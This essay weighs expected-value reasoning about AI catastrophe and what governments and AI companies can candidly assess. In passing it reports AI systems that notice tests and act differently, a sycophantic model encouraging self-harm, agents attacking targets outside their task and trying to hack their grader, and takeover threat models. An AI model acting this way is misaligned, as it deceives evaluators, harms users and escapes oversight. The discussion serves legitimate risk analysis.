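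But the simulation probably does not describe possible worlds. Bates mixed answers from different people, so the spread reflects how much they disagreed, not how unsure each of them was. Someone certain that a step has a 50% chance and someone torn between 1% and 99% would both have answered 50%. A few very optimistic answers also had a large effect. When Bates removed the lowest tenth of answers, the geometric mean rose to about 7%.

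Bates admits that the method is also very sensitive to links between the steps. In the simpler case, suppose the six chances are equally likely to be all 10% or all 90%, perhaps because they all depend on how hard AI is to control. The mean then rises from 1.6% to about 27%. Drawing the answers independently assumes that there are no such links. This may be the most important assumption in the calculation, because someone who finds that AI is hard to align would also have reason to expect trouble containing it.

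### Whether a decision needs a single number

Bayesians, who think a rational person's uncertainty can always be expressed as definite probabilities, can reply to all of this with the earlier argument from choices. A government that buys or declines the $1 million precaution has in effect judged the chance of the $1 billion loss to be above or below 1 in 1,000, so it might as well choose the number carefully.

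Pearl adds an argument against using Belief to make decisions. Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich, and Peter will toss a coin to guess which. Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but his Belief in winning is 0, because neither result of the toss would by itself prove Peter right. The Belief rises to 0.5 if Paul learns that the sandwich is ham, and also if he learns that it is turkey. Someone guided by Belief might therefore pay to learn which sandwich it is, even though the answer doesn't change the chance of winning.

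This seems to me a decisive objection to betting according to Belief, but it does not show that experts should report only a single number. Often every reasonable number leads to the same choice. The minister's two averages, 0.126 and 0.018, are both far above the break-even probability of 1 in 1,000, so either would justify the $1 million precaution. If the precaution cost $50 million, the break-even probability would be 5%, and buying it would be justified by the arithmetic mean but not by the geometric mean. The minister could still pick a number, but ought to know that the decision then depends on the choice of average and not on anything the experts discovered. It may be better to look for more evidence, or to use one of the rules for choosing with a range of probabilities.

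A careful Bayesian can accept most of this. Whether to pay for more research depends on how far the results might move the estimate, so a Bayesian would want the whole distribution as well as its average. It is also easy to calculate a single number from a fuller statement, but impossible to do the reverse.

Lohn therefore proposes the modest change that officials keep asking experts for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and how strong it is against one. Lohn concedes that the answers may be no more accurate than probabilities, since experts have had less practice at giving such answers. The extra questions are still worth asking because they take little effort and the answers would show whether two experts disagree about the evidence or about how to treat what nobody knows.

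Lohn suggests that a high Plausibility might lead governments to act more aggressively. But any danger that nobody has studied has a Plausibility of 1, because there is no evidence against it. So does the claim that a new and untested safety measure would make things worse. A government that responded to Plausibility alone would therefore have as much reason to fear the measure as the danger.

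## Whether too little is known to say what must be done

A government could have a perfectly reliable probability of an AI catastrophe and still not know how to prevent one. This is the starting point of an argument that nobody can yet say what must be done:

1. To say which actions are needed, someone must know how the harm would arise and what each action would do to it.
2. For catastrophic risk from AI, nobody knows either of these well enough.
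3. So nobody can yet specify the needed actions.

Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 50% could accept every step of the argument, because it does not assume that the risk is small. It is also separate from the case against assigning probabilities to extinction, because it concerns remedies.

### Strategic clarity

Some people who have worked on the problem for years accept much of this argument, though few defend it in exactly this form. Luke Muehlhauser, who led grantmaking on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2021 that the field lacked "strategic clarity", meaning that people could not tell which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. An intermediate goal, such as a licensing law or a treaty, matters mainly for what it leads to. After hundreds of hours of discussion with experienced people in the field, Muehlhauser found very little agreement about which goals would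 do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether existential risk is lower with faster or slower AI progress.

Muehlhauser still thought some things were worth doing. Open Philanthropy paid for research on AI alignment and on how AI might develop, and for training people who might later influence important decisions. Muehlhauser advised individuals to build skills and credibility for a possible "crunch time", a period of 1 to 20 years in which people would make most of the decisions that matter. This is a sensible response to the argument, because someone who doesn't know which measure to take can still expect competent people to be useful once the answer is clearer.

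One reader doubted that anyone had tried very hard to find the answer. The reader had seen little ordinary planning, such as listing plausible goals, mapping out near-term futures or running exercises. The research organisation Rethink Priorities did some of this work soon afterwards. It contacted 229 people in late 2022 for its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, and 107 of them gave their views on funding 53 possible goals. They also described their "theory of victory", meaning their main plan for how humanity could manage advanced AI and get lasting good results.

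Muehlhauser was writing five years ago, and agreement has since grown on some points. In memos for the February 2026 summit on existential security, attendees broadly agreed that voluntary safety commitments need independent oversight. They still disagreed about how well alignment was going, and about whether having AI do the alignment research was a strategy or only a hope.

### A break-even rule

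Simple arithmetic shows how much someone has to know before acting. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody takes a measure, L the loss it would cause, c the cost of the measure, and r the share of the risk that the measure removes. The expected benefit is p × r × L, so the measure is worth taking if

p > c/(rL).

Suppose the measure costs $10 billion, the catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, and the measure removes 5% of the risk (r = 5%). The break-even probability is then $10 billion/(0.05 × $10 trillion), or 2%. In the earlier example of the million-dollar precaution, r was 100%.

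The formula can be used without knowing how the catastrophe would happen. A household can buy a smoke alarm without knowing whether a fire would start in the kitchen or in the wiring. Knowing how fires start helps in estimating r, but a rough estimate is often enough. If the measure removed only 3% of the risk, the break-even probability would rise from 2% to 3.3%, and someone who put the risk at 10% would still take the measure. The first step of the argument therefore requires too much knowledge, at least where people are confident that a measure would help.

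The result changes a lot if they are not confident. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the measure would cut the risk by 5% and a 40% chance that it would raise the risk by 5%. On average it would then remove only 1% of the risk (0.6 × 5% − 0.4 × 5%), and the break-even probability would rise to 10%.

| Chance that the measure backfires | Average share of risk removed | Break-even probability of catastrophe |
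|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 3% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 1% | 10% |
| 45% | 0.5% | 20% |
| 50% | 0% | None is high enough |

This assumes that a backfire would raise the risk by as much as the measure is meant to lower it. If the measure could raise the risk by only 1%, a 40% chance of backfiring would put the break-even probability at about 3.8%.

The same numbers can be used to compare two kinds of research. Suppose a government puts the risk at 10% and the chance of a backfire at 40%, so the measure just breaks even. If a study could show whether the measure would help, the government could adopt it only in that case. There is a 60% chance that it would help, and the net gain would then be 0.1 × 0.05 × 10,000 − 10, or 40. The study is therefore worth 24 on average, more than twice the cost of the measure.

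Now suppose the 10% is the average of two equally likely risks, 0% and 20%, and a different study, of the danger itself, would show which is correct. If the risk is 20%, the measure has an average net gain of 0.2 × 0.01 × 10,000 − 10, or 10. The chance of that result is one in two, so the study is worth only 5. In this example, not knowing whether the measure lowers or raises the risk matters almost five times as much as not knowing the size of the danger. If the chance of a backfire is only 5%, the study of the danger is still worth 5, but the study of the measure is worth only 3.

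The founding of Anthropic shows how hard it can be to tell, even afterwards, whether an action raised or lowered the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the company's chief executive, Amodei (2026), defends a strategy called the "Race to the Top", in which a careful company succeeds commercially and its rivals copy its safety practices. Amodei admits that this works better for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic has encouraged others both to be safer and to race towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because even the best current safety practices are badly inadequate. Several years of experience have not settled the matter, because nobody can observe what the industry would have done without Anthropic.

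### Cluelessness

Philosophers use the word "cluelessness" for not knowing whether an action will do more good than harm, counting all its consequences. In an example from James Lenman, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman. This seems good, but the woman turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that cases like this should not trouble us much. The bandit had no more reason to expect a tyrant among the woman's descendants than to expect one as a result of killing her. These remote possibilities cancel out, so the bandit can decide based on the foreseeable effects. Greaves is more concerned about what she calls complex cluelessness, where there are some reasons to expect an action's unforeseen effects to be better than those of the alternative, other reasons to expect them to be worse, and no clear way to weigh these reasons.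 For example, saving children from malaria may change the size of the population for generations, and there are arguments both that this would be good and that it would be bad.

Many proposals about AI seem to reduce some risks while increasing others. A law that slows American companies gives their safety researchers more time, but it may also help less careful developers elsewhere catch up. There is no reason to think these effects are equal, so we can't assume they cancel out.

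Someone in this position might only be able to say that the chance of a backfire is between 30% and 60%. In the earlier example, the break-even probability would be 5% if that chance were 30%, but no probability would justify the measure if it were 60%. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen argues that under one plausible rule for choosing with such imprecise beliefs, people who care equally about everyone, now and in the future, need not prefer giving to a highly effective malaria charity over one that grants wishes to sick children.

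But this does not favour inaction. A government that leaves AI alone can't foresee the long-run results of doing so either, so under the rule Mogensen considers, acting and not acting would both be permissible. The argument also applies to much of what governments already do. Nobody knows all the long-run effects of building a hospital, but most people would rather reject a standard that no hospital could meet than stop building hospitals.

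Greaves has suggested that one response is to focus on actions aimed directly at the long-run future, such as reducing the risk of extinction. This would help with AI only if someone knew which actions reduce the risk. A more practical response is to prefer measures that take effect soon and do not depend on the reactions of many other people. For example, fixing a flaw in a hospital's software is much less likely to backfire than trying to change the course of a race between countries.

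### What researchers can and cannot assess

In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) describe the assessment of loss of control as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". More than 100 people from 13 countries, including staff of AI developers and government safety institutes, contributed to the paper's list of open problems.

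The worst behaviour testers find in an AI system is only a lower limit on how badly it might behave. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI's tests reportedly missed that a version of its GPT-4o model was excessively sycophantic, and the model later encouraged some users in unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. In a large competition, participants found more than 60,000 ways around the safeguards of 19 AI systems. Casper and Mindermann conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability or behaviour.

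Some models can also detect when they are being tested and behave differently. The evaluator Apollo Research found so many signs of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it decided its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. This makes both dangers and remedies harder to judge. If a model misbehaves less in tests after a new kind of training, the training may have improved its behaviour or made it better at recognising tests. In the second case, the training could increase the risk, because developers might release a dangerous model with more confidence than before.

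Besides the active and passive routes to loss of control described earlier, researchers have to consider that people might deliberately release highly autonomous systems. Developers also increasingly use AI to supervise other AI, and Casper and Mindermann warn that people may struggle to check whether that supervision works. Someone who knew how to prevent loss of control by one route would not necessarily know how to prevent it by the others.

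The second step of the argument is therefore largely right about loss of control but less convincing about other dangers. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, they consider the science comparatively mature and say the main obstacles are a lack of common standards and slow adoption. Developers could also give outside evaluators deeper access to their models without exposing trade secrets, but many have not built the infrastructure for it.

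Success against these smaller harms doesn't show that the same methods would prevent a catastrophe. But some measures against catastrophe also don't require understanding AI well. For example, if companies that sell synthetic DNA screened every order, they could stop some people from making biological weapons, whichever AI model those people had used.

The organisers of the Singapore meeting wanted governments and companies to invest more in safety research, which gave contributors a reason to emphasise unsolved problems. But contributors from AI companies had little to gain from admitting that tests of their products were unreliable. The contributors' assessment may also soon be out of date. In July Casper and Mindermann judged that AI systems were not yet capable enough to cause a loss of control. By September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that a swarm of AI agents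 could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He was writing after a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task, including the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the system that was grading them.

### Halting development

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reject the argument entirely. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they claim to know that a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence is needed.

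They argue that developers train AI systems and do not design their goals directly. Training rewards certain behaviour, but the goals that produce this behaviour may be very different from what the developers wanted. A superintelligent system with such goals would eventually use the resources that people need to live. Developers could not fix the problem by trial and error, because nobody would survive the first serious mistake.

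Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a superintelligence would kill everyone. They compare the situation to a game between a beginner and a top chess program, where anyone can predict who will win but nobody can predict the moves. This is a good objection to the idea that one must know how a harm would arise in order to predict it. But the analogy assumes that the program is trying to win, so it supports the claim that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence without showing that such a conflict would happen.

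Supporters of a halt must also believe that governments can detect secret projects, that the halt would last until someone solved the problem, and that enforcing it would not cause a comparable disaster. Uncertainty about these things matters less to someone who already thinks extinction is likely. If the chance of extinction is 95%, a measure that backfires can add at most 5 percentage points, while one that works could remove up to 95. If the chance is 1%, a measure can remove at most 1 point and could add far more. People who disagree about the danger can therefore reasonably disagree about a risky remedy, even if they agree on how likely it is to work.

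In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Someone could sign this without being nearly certain of disaster, because they think developers should have to show that their work is safe before imposing the risk on everyone else.

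### Slowing down

In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, puts the number of signatories at 1,224. The signatories warned that automating AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone.

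The letter's signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) called the letter careful and slightly vague. But Mowshowitz points out that the signatories were asking for preparations, not for a slowdown now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also notes that they did not call for a stop or a pause.

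A person can support this request without knowing whether slowing down would help. In the earlier example, a measure with a 60% chance of helping would bring a net gain of 40 if it did. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that anyone finds out in time whether it would help. The option to use the measure is then worth 0.5 × 0.6 × 40, or 12, so it would make sense to spend up to 12 on the tools needed to use it. This assumes that governments would not use the tools if slowing down turned out to be harmful, which is not guaranteed.

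Amodei goes further and wants companies to slow down now. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models are far more informative, so Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. If this is right, the same measure can be nearly useless at one time and valuable a few years later, and the disagreement Muehlhauser found in 2021 may have been partly about timing.

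In November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and measures to pace frontier AI development. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that the proposal includes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. Amodei also suggested giving the government the power to block training or releases.

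Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, because it would delay great benefits and authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He also believes that people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. In this view, the chance of disaster depends on how carefully people develop and govern the technology.

Someone who favours Amodei's plan must therefore believe that extra time would produce better safety methods, that two or three months is long enough to matter, and that less careful developers would not overtake those who wait. Others in the industry also worry about speed. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

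Mowshowitz objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good choices can make the risks very small. The criticism is fair, because risk can depend on people's choices even when no available choice makes it acceptable. A designer's choices affect whether a bridge will stand, for example, but if the materials are poor enough, no design will be safe.

### Sacks's criticism of Amodei's plan

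David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, criticised the plan from the other side. According to VandeHei and Allen, Sacks called it "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would benefit from rules that their smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. A big company with a single family of models can easily absorb the fixed costs of audits and assessments, but businesses that make many small, customised models would find them much harder to bear.

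This is a serious objection to applying the same rules to every model. Lawmakers could avoid much of the problem by covering only the most powerful models. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and modify, and exempting those would leave some of the danger in place. Sacks's point about costs also does not show whether the measures would reduce the risk, since rules that benefit large companies can still make everyone safer.

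Sacks had already set out an alternative in September. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks told the companies they were free to slow down by themselves. He said they needed neither an exemption from competition law, which would let them "form a cartel", nor a government approval process, because product liability and market pressure already discipline them. *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (CBS News, 2026) quotes him as saying of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

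Liability can work well for ordinary harms, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. It works less well for catastrophes. A company with $100 billion in assets cannot pay for $1 trillion of damage, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the last $900 billion, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Sacks's proposal therefore depends on a belief that such disasters are very unlikely, or that the steps companies take to avoid smaller lawsuits would also prevent them. Amodei, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, wants to keep existing liability and add regulation.

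Other critics accept that AI development needs limits but don't trust the companies to set them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A government that shared this worry might adopt some of Amodei's measures but give the companies less say in how those measures work.

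### Resilience and faster development

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that forecasts of extinction can justify restrictions, and would rather make society better able to withstand harm from AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations change slowly. They recommend measures such as reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers and strengthening computer network defences. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands, partly because one company's mistake could then affect everyone.

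Much of this would help whether the danger is large or small, and it requires little knowledge of how AI systems work internally. Casper and Mindermann also give resilience a larger role than the 2025 edition of the consensus did, because recent incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough. But they want resilience in addition to prevention. Relying on resilience instead of prevention assumes that disasters will be small enough to recover from and that defenders will have time to adapt. If one AI system could do permanent damage before anyone responded, better incident reports would come too late.

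The case for developing AI faster rests on the harm that delay would do. Amodei, although in favour of slowing down, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and recalls a father who died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. The investor Marc Andreessen went much further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), comparing deaths to murder if AI could have prevented them but someone stopped that AI from being built.

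The harm from delaying advanced AI could be very large. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that a one-year delay would lead to 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today and treat every death as equally bad, the delay would be worth it if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 6 million/8 billion, or 0.075 percentage points. If AI could have prevented all 60 million deaths, the threshold would be 0.75 points.

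To justify a year's delay, someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 10% would need to believe that the delay removes at least 0.75% of that risk in the first case and 7.5% in the second. Someone who thinks the risk is 0.05% could not justify the delay in either case, even if it removed the risk completely. Supporters of faster development can therefore argue that the danger is tiny, that AI's benefits would come very quickly, or that delay would do little for safety. They can also argue that delay would make AI more dangerous, for example by letting a less careful country take the lead.

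### Needed, sufficient and worth doing

A measure is needed, in the strict sense, if the risk would remain unacceptable without it, whatever else people did, though people often treat a measure as needed simply because it would help. A measure is sufficient if it would make the risk acceptable on its own. It is worth doing if its expected benefits are greater than its costs, compared with the available alternatives.

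Showing that a measure is sufficient requires ruling out every route to catastrophe that it leaves open. Researchers can't do this for loss of control, because their tests do not show the worst that a system might do. The argument from ignorance therefore succeeds against the claim that passing the current tests makes a powerful model safe, and equally against the claim that a 90-day wait, or a set of resilience measures, would be enough.

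Showing that a measure is necessary requires ruling out every alternative. Yudkowsky and Soares try to do this by arguing that no version of the current methods can produce a safe superintelligence. A reader who isn't convinced can still think a halt might be wise, but not that it is the only way to avoid disaster.

Some claims about what a particular goal requires hold even if the probability of catastrophe is unknown. If rival countries are to slow down together, each will probably need a way to check that the others are complying. If a company's safety promises are to reassure outsiders, someone independent must be able to check them. But people who reject these goals will have no reason to accept the measures needed to achieve them.

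The argument is weakest against the claim that a particular measure is worth taking. Supporting that claim requires only a rough idea of the measure's cost, confidence that it is more likely to help than to harm, and some reason to think its effect would be large enough to justify the cost. Screening orders for synthetic DNA and giving independent evaluators secure access to models may both meet this test. A worldwide halt may also meet it, but concluding that it does requires much more definite beliefs about the danger and about how governments would behave.

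The same ignorance counts against people who say that no new measures are needed. Anyone who claims that existing liability law is enough has to explain how it would deal with routes to catastrophe that nobody yet understands.

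## Why candid assessment is hard

Candid assessment means saying what one believes about a danger and the response it calls for, as confidently as one believes it. Someone can fall short of this without lying, for example by recommending a measure they privately think is too weak. People inside the AI companies know some things that outsiders are uncertain about, and they do not always share them. People outside the companies also have reasons to sound more or less worried than they are.

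### Information inside the companies

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its own models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. METR, which tests AI models, also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the private one, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

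In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version of the report implied a pace 1.97 times the old one. The public version said "less than two", which would have fitted 1.5 just as well, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

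The public wording was only a mild failure of candour, because it matched Anthropic's best guess. But the company left out how unsure it was, even though a twofold difference mattered for its own safety policy.

Anthropic gave METR unusually wide access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between 12 August and 29 October, the evaluators studied internal training data and test scores for unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Most of them concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Brinsa, they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or three times. METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had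 found most informative.

Anthropic told METR that it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. That may well be true, and if faster development is dangerous, publishing the details could make AI less safe. But the same secrecy protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and outsiders can't tell which passages it would have removed if it had no competitors.

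The missing evidence matters for some of METR's most important conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop development from accelerating further, but that Anthropic had removed the analysis of bottlenecks. Mowshowitz, who expects very fast progress to end badly, supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena the company. If officials read the evidence in confidence, rivals would learn nothing from it, but the public would still have to trust someone else's account of what it showed.

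Anthropic had even more control over an earlier review. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company could have blocked publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. If a company blocked three reviews out of ten, the reviewers who wrote the other seven could all truthfully say that it had removed nothing.

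There is no sign that Anthropic has done this, and METR has publicly criticized the company. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the company had not adequately supported its conclusion. It thought a staff survey used in the report was little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming things in August that it did not have to disclose. One disclosure concerned an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were using it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anyone who followed only public releases would have missed it. A company that discloses more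 also gives its critics more to criticize, so the one with the longest list of published faults may be the most candid.

Full access would not end the disagreement, because insiders are uncertain too. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR thought the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. Both could be right, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run. But an employee who honestly reported a twelvefold speed-up could easily mislead an outsider about how fast the models were improving.

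### Interests in alarm and in reassurance

Some of the best evidence that funding affects researchers' conclusions comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017) reviewed comparisons of drug and medical-device studies with different funders. Studies funded by manufacturers were 27% more likely to find that a product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Manufacturers benefit from favourable findings about their products, but an AI company may also benefit from unfavourable ones.

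Reassurance helps companies sell AI systems and keep regulators away, while alarm can advertise how powerful the systems are and support rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic trying to convince investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were not too dangerous. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* points out that in the same two weeks they published warnings about the speed of AI progress, released their most powerful models yet and filed to sell shares to the public.

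Similar motives exist outside the companies. A safety organisation whose donors fear extinction may lose funding if it concludes that the danger is small. An academic who has spent years arguing that AI is overhyped would be embarrassed to announce a change of mind. Such a motive is a reason to check someone's evidence, but it does not show that they are wrong.

*Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) quotes a post by Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 to raise the alarm. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear privately. If the warnings were mainly hype, we would expect executives to sound more worried in public than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade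 at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that senior employees tend to be the most concerned. According to Fortune (2026), Marks said companies keep building anyway because of commercial pressure and the fear that less responsible competitors would take the lead.

Two months later, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies, that many employees no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the models feared executives would put profits first.

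OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Hype is a poor explanation for what these employees told Mills. A company can't earn money from its best product if it can't release it, and an anonymous source gets no public credit. But Mills does not say what share of staff hold these views, and worried employees have more reason than their colleagues to talk to a reporter. The charge that companies want rules to protect themselves from competition is harder to dismiss, because someone can sincerely fear a technology and still benefit from the regulation they propose.

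A warning is good evidence of danger only if the person would have been less likely to give it without the danger. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 10% chance that a company's newest model is too dangerous to release. If the chief executive would issue a warning 90% of the time when this is true and 60% when it is false, a warning should raise the outsider's estimate only to about 14%. If a particular engineer would have a 6% chance of resigning in protest when it is true and a 1% chance when it is false, that engineer's resignation should raise the estimate from 10% to 40%. But in a company with thousands of employees, someone will probably resign either way, so learning only that someone resigned is much weaker evidence.

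Employees can also lose a great deal by speaking. In May 2024 Piper reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI later released former employees from these promises. The following month 13 current and former employees of AI companies signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements often let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be failing to address those concerns.

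### Recommending what seems possible

An adviser who believes only drastic action would be enough may still recommend a modest measure because it is more likely to become law. Holden Karnofsky, a funder and writer on AI risk whose wife is Anthropic's president, was unusually open about this in *We're Not Ready* (2023). He wrote that he would pause AI development worldwide if the choice were his alone, but doubted that campaigning for a pause was the best course. He supported policies under which companies promise to take precautions as their models become dangerously capable, partly because both supporters and opponents of a pause could accept them.

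The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended modest policy proposals in general in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He argued that democracies mostly change policy in small steps, so an analyst who proposes a large change will usually have no influence. He also thought that nobody can predict the results of a large change very well, whereas a government can take a small step, see what happens and correct it. This second reason is weaker for dangers where a mistake might be impossible to correct.

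A modest proposal can be the better one to campaign for even if a drastic one would reduce risk more. Suppose an adviser thinks a worldwide halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by 5 percentage points and a law requiring audits would lower it by 0.5 points. The adviser has time to campaign for only one, and expects to raise the chance of a halt by 1 percentage point or the chance of the audit law by 20. Campaigning for the halt would then lower the risk by 0.05 points on average, and campaigning for audits would lower it by 0.1 points. But if the adviser could raise the chance of a halt by 3 points, campaigning for it would lower the risk by 0.15 points and be the better choice.

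Advisers can easily make an error of that size, because people are poor judges of what others would support. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) surveyed more than 6,000 Americans about major climate policies. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported the policies, but the average respondent estimated support at only 37% to 43%. If advisers made the same mistake about AI, they would rule out measures that voters would accept. Officials would then hear only modest proposals and conclude that nothing stronger had serious support.

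In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Nate Soares argues for speaking plainly because listeners pick up on a speaker's embarrassment. He thinks they are more likely to take the fear of extinction seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious concern rather than as something shameful. This is plausible, but it rests mainly on the experience of Soares and like-minded people, and officials who found the message absurd may have been too polite to tell them.

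Climate advisers had a similar argument when governments were trying to limit warming to 2°C. Oliver Geden, in *Climate advisers must maintain integrity* (2015), warned that advisers were under pressure to keep describing the target as achievable while emissions continued to rise. Kevin Anderson, in *Duality in climate science* (2015), complained that scientists had made the target look achievable by assuming that people would later remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Politicians who relied on such scenarios could believe that modest cuts were enough. An adviser on AI who would prefer a halt but recommends audits without saying so may mislead officials in the same way.

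It is less clear whether extreme proposals make modest ones look reasonable or discredit them by association. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested this with 2,772 people, using descriptions of animal rights and climate campaigns. A radical group increased support for a moderate group in the same movement when its tactics were radical, but not when only its aims were. So the experiments give little reason to think that calling for a halt, without disruptive tactics, would help or harm a campaign for audits.

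Advisers can avoid much of this dispute by saying separately what would reduce the risk enough and what a government could pass this year. Karnofsky's essay did roughly this, so an official could accept its political advice while knowing that he wanted more. In *The Honest Broker* (2007), Roger Pielke Jr. similarly distinguishes advisers who campaign for one option from those who set out a range of options and leave the choice to the people responsible for it. But an opponent can quote the drastic answer to discredit the modest one, and campaigners who depend on a broad coalition may reasonably fear that.

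### Fear of seeming extreme

Even someone with no money at stake and no law to pass may hesitate to sound alarming. In *Climate change prediction: Erring on the side of least drama?* (2013), Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier climate forecasts with what had happened since. They found that climate scientists, whom critics had often accused of alarmism, had underestimated changes more often than they had overestimated them. For example, in 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, projected as its best estimate that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year from 1990. Satellites measured a rise of about 3.3 millimetres a year between 1993 and 2006.

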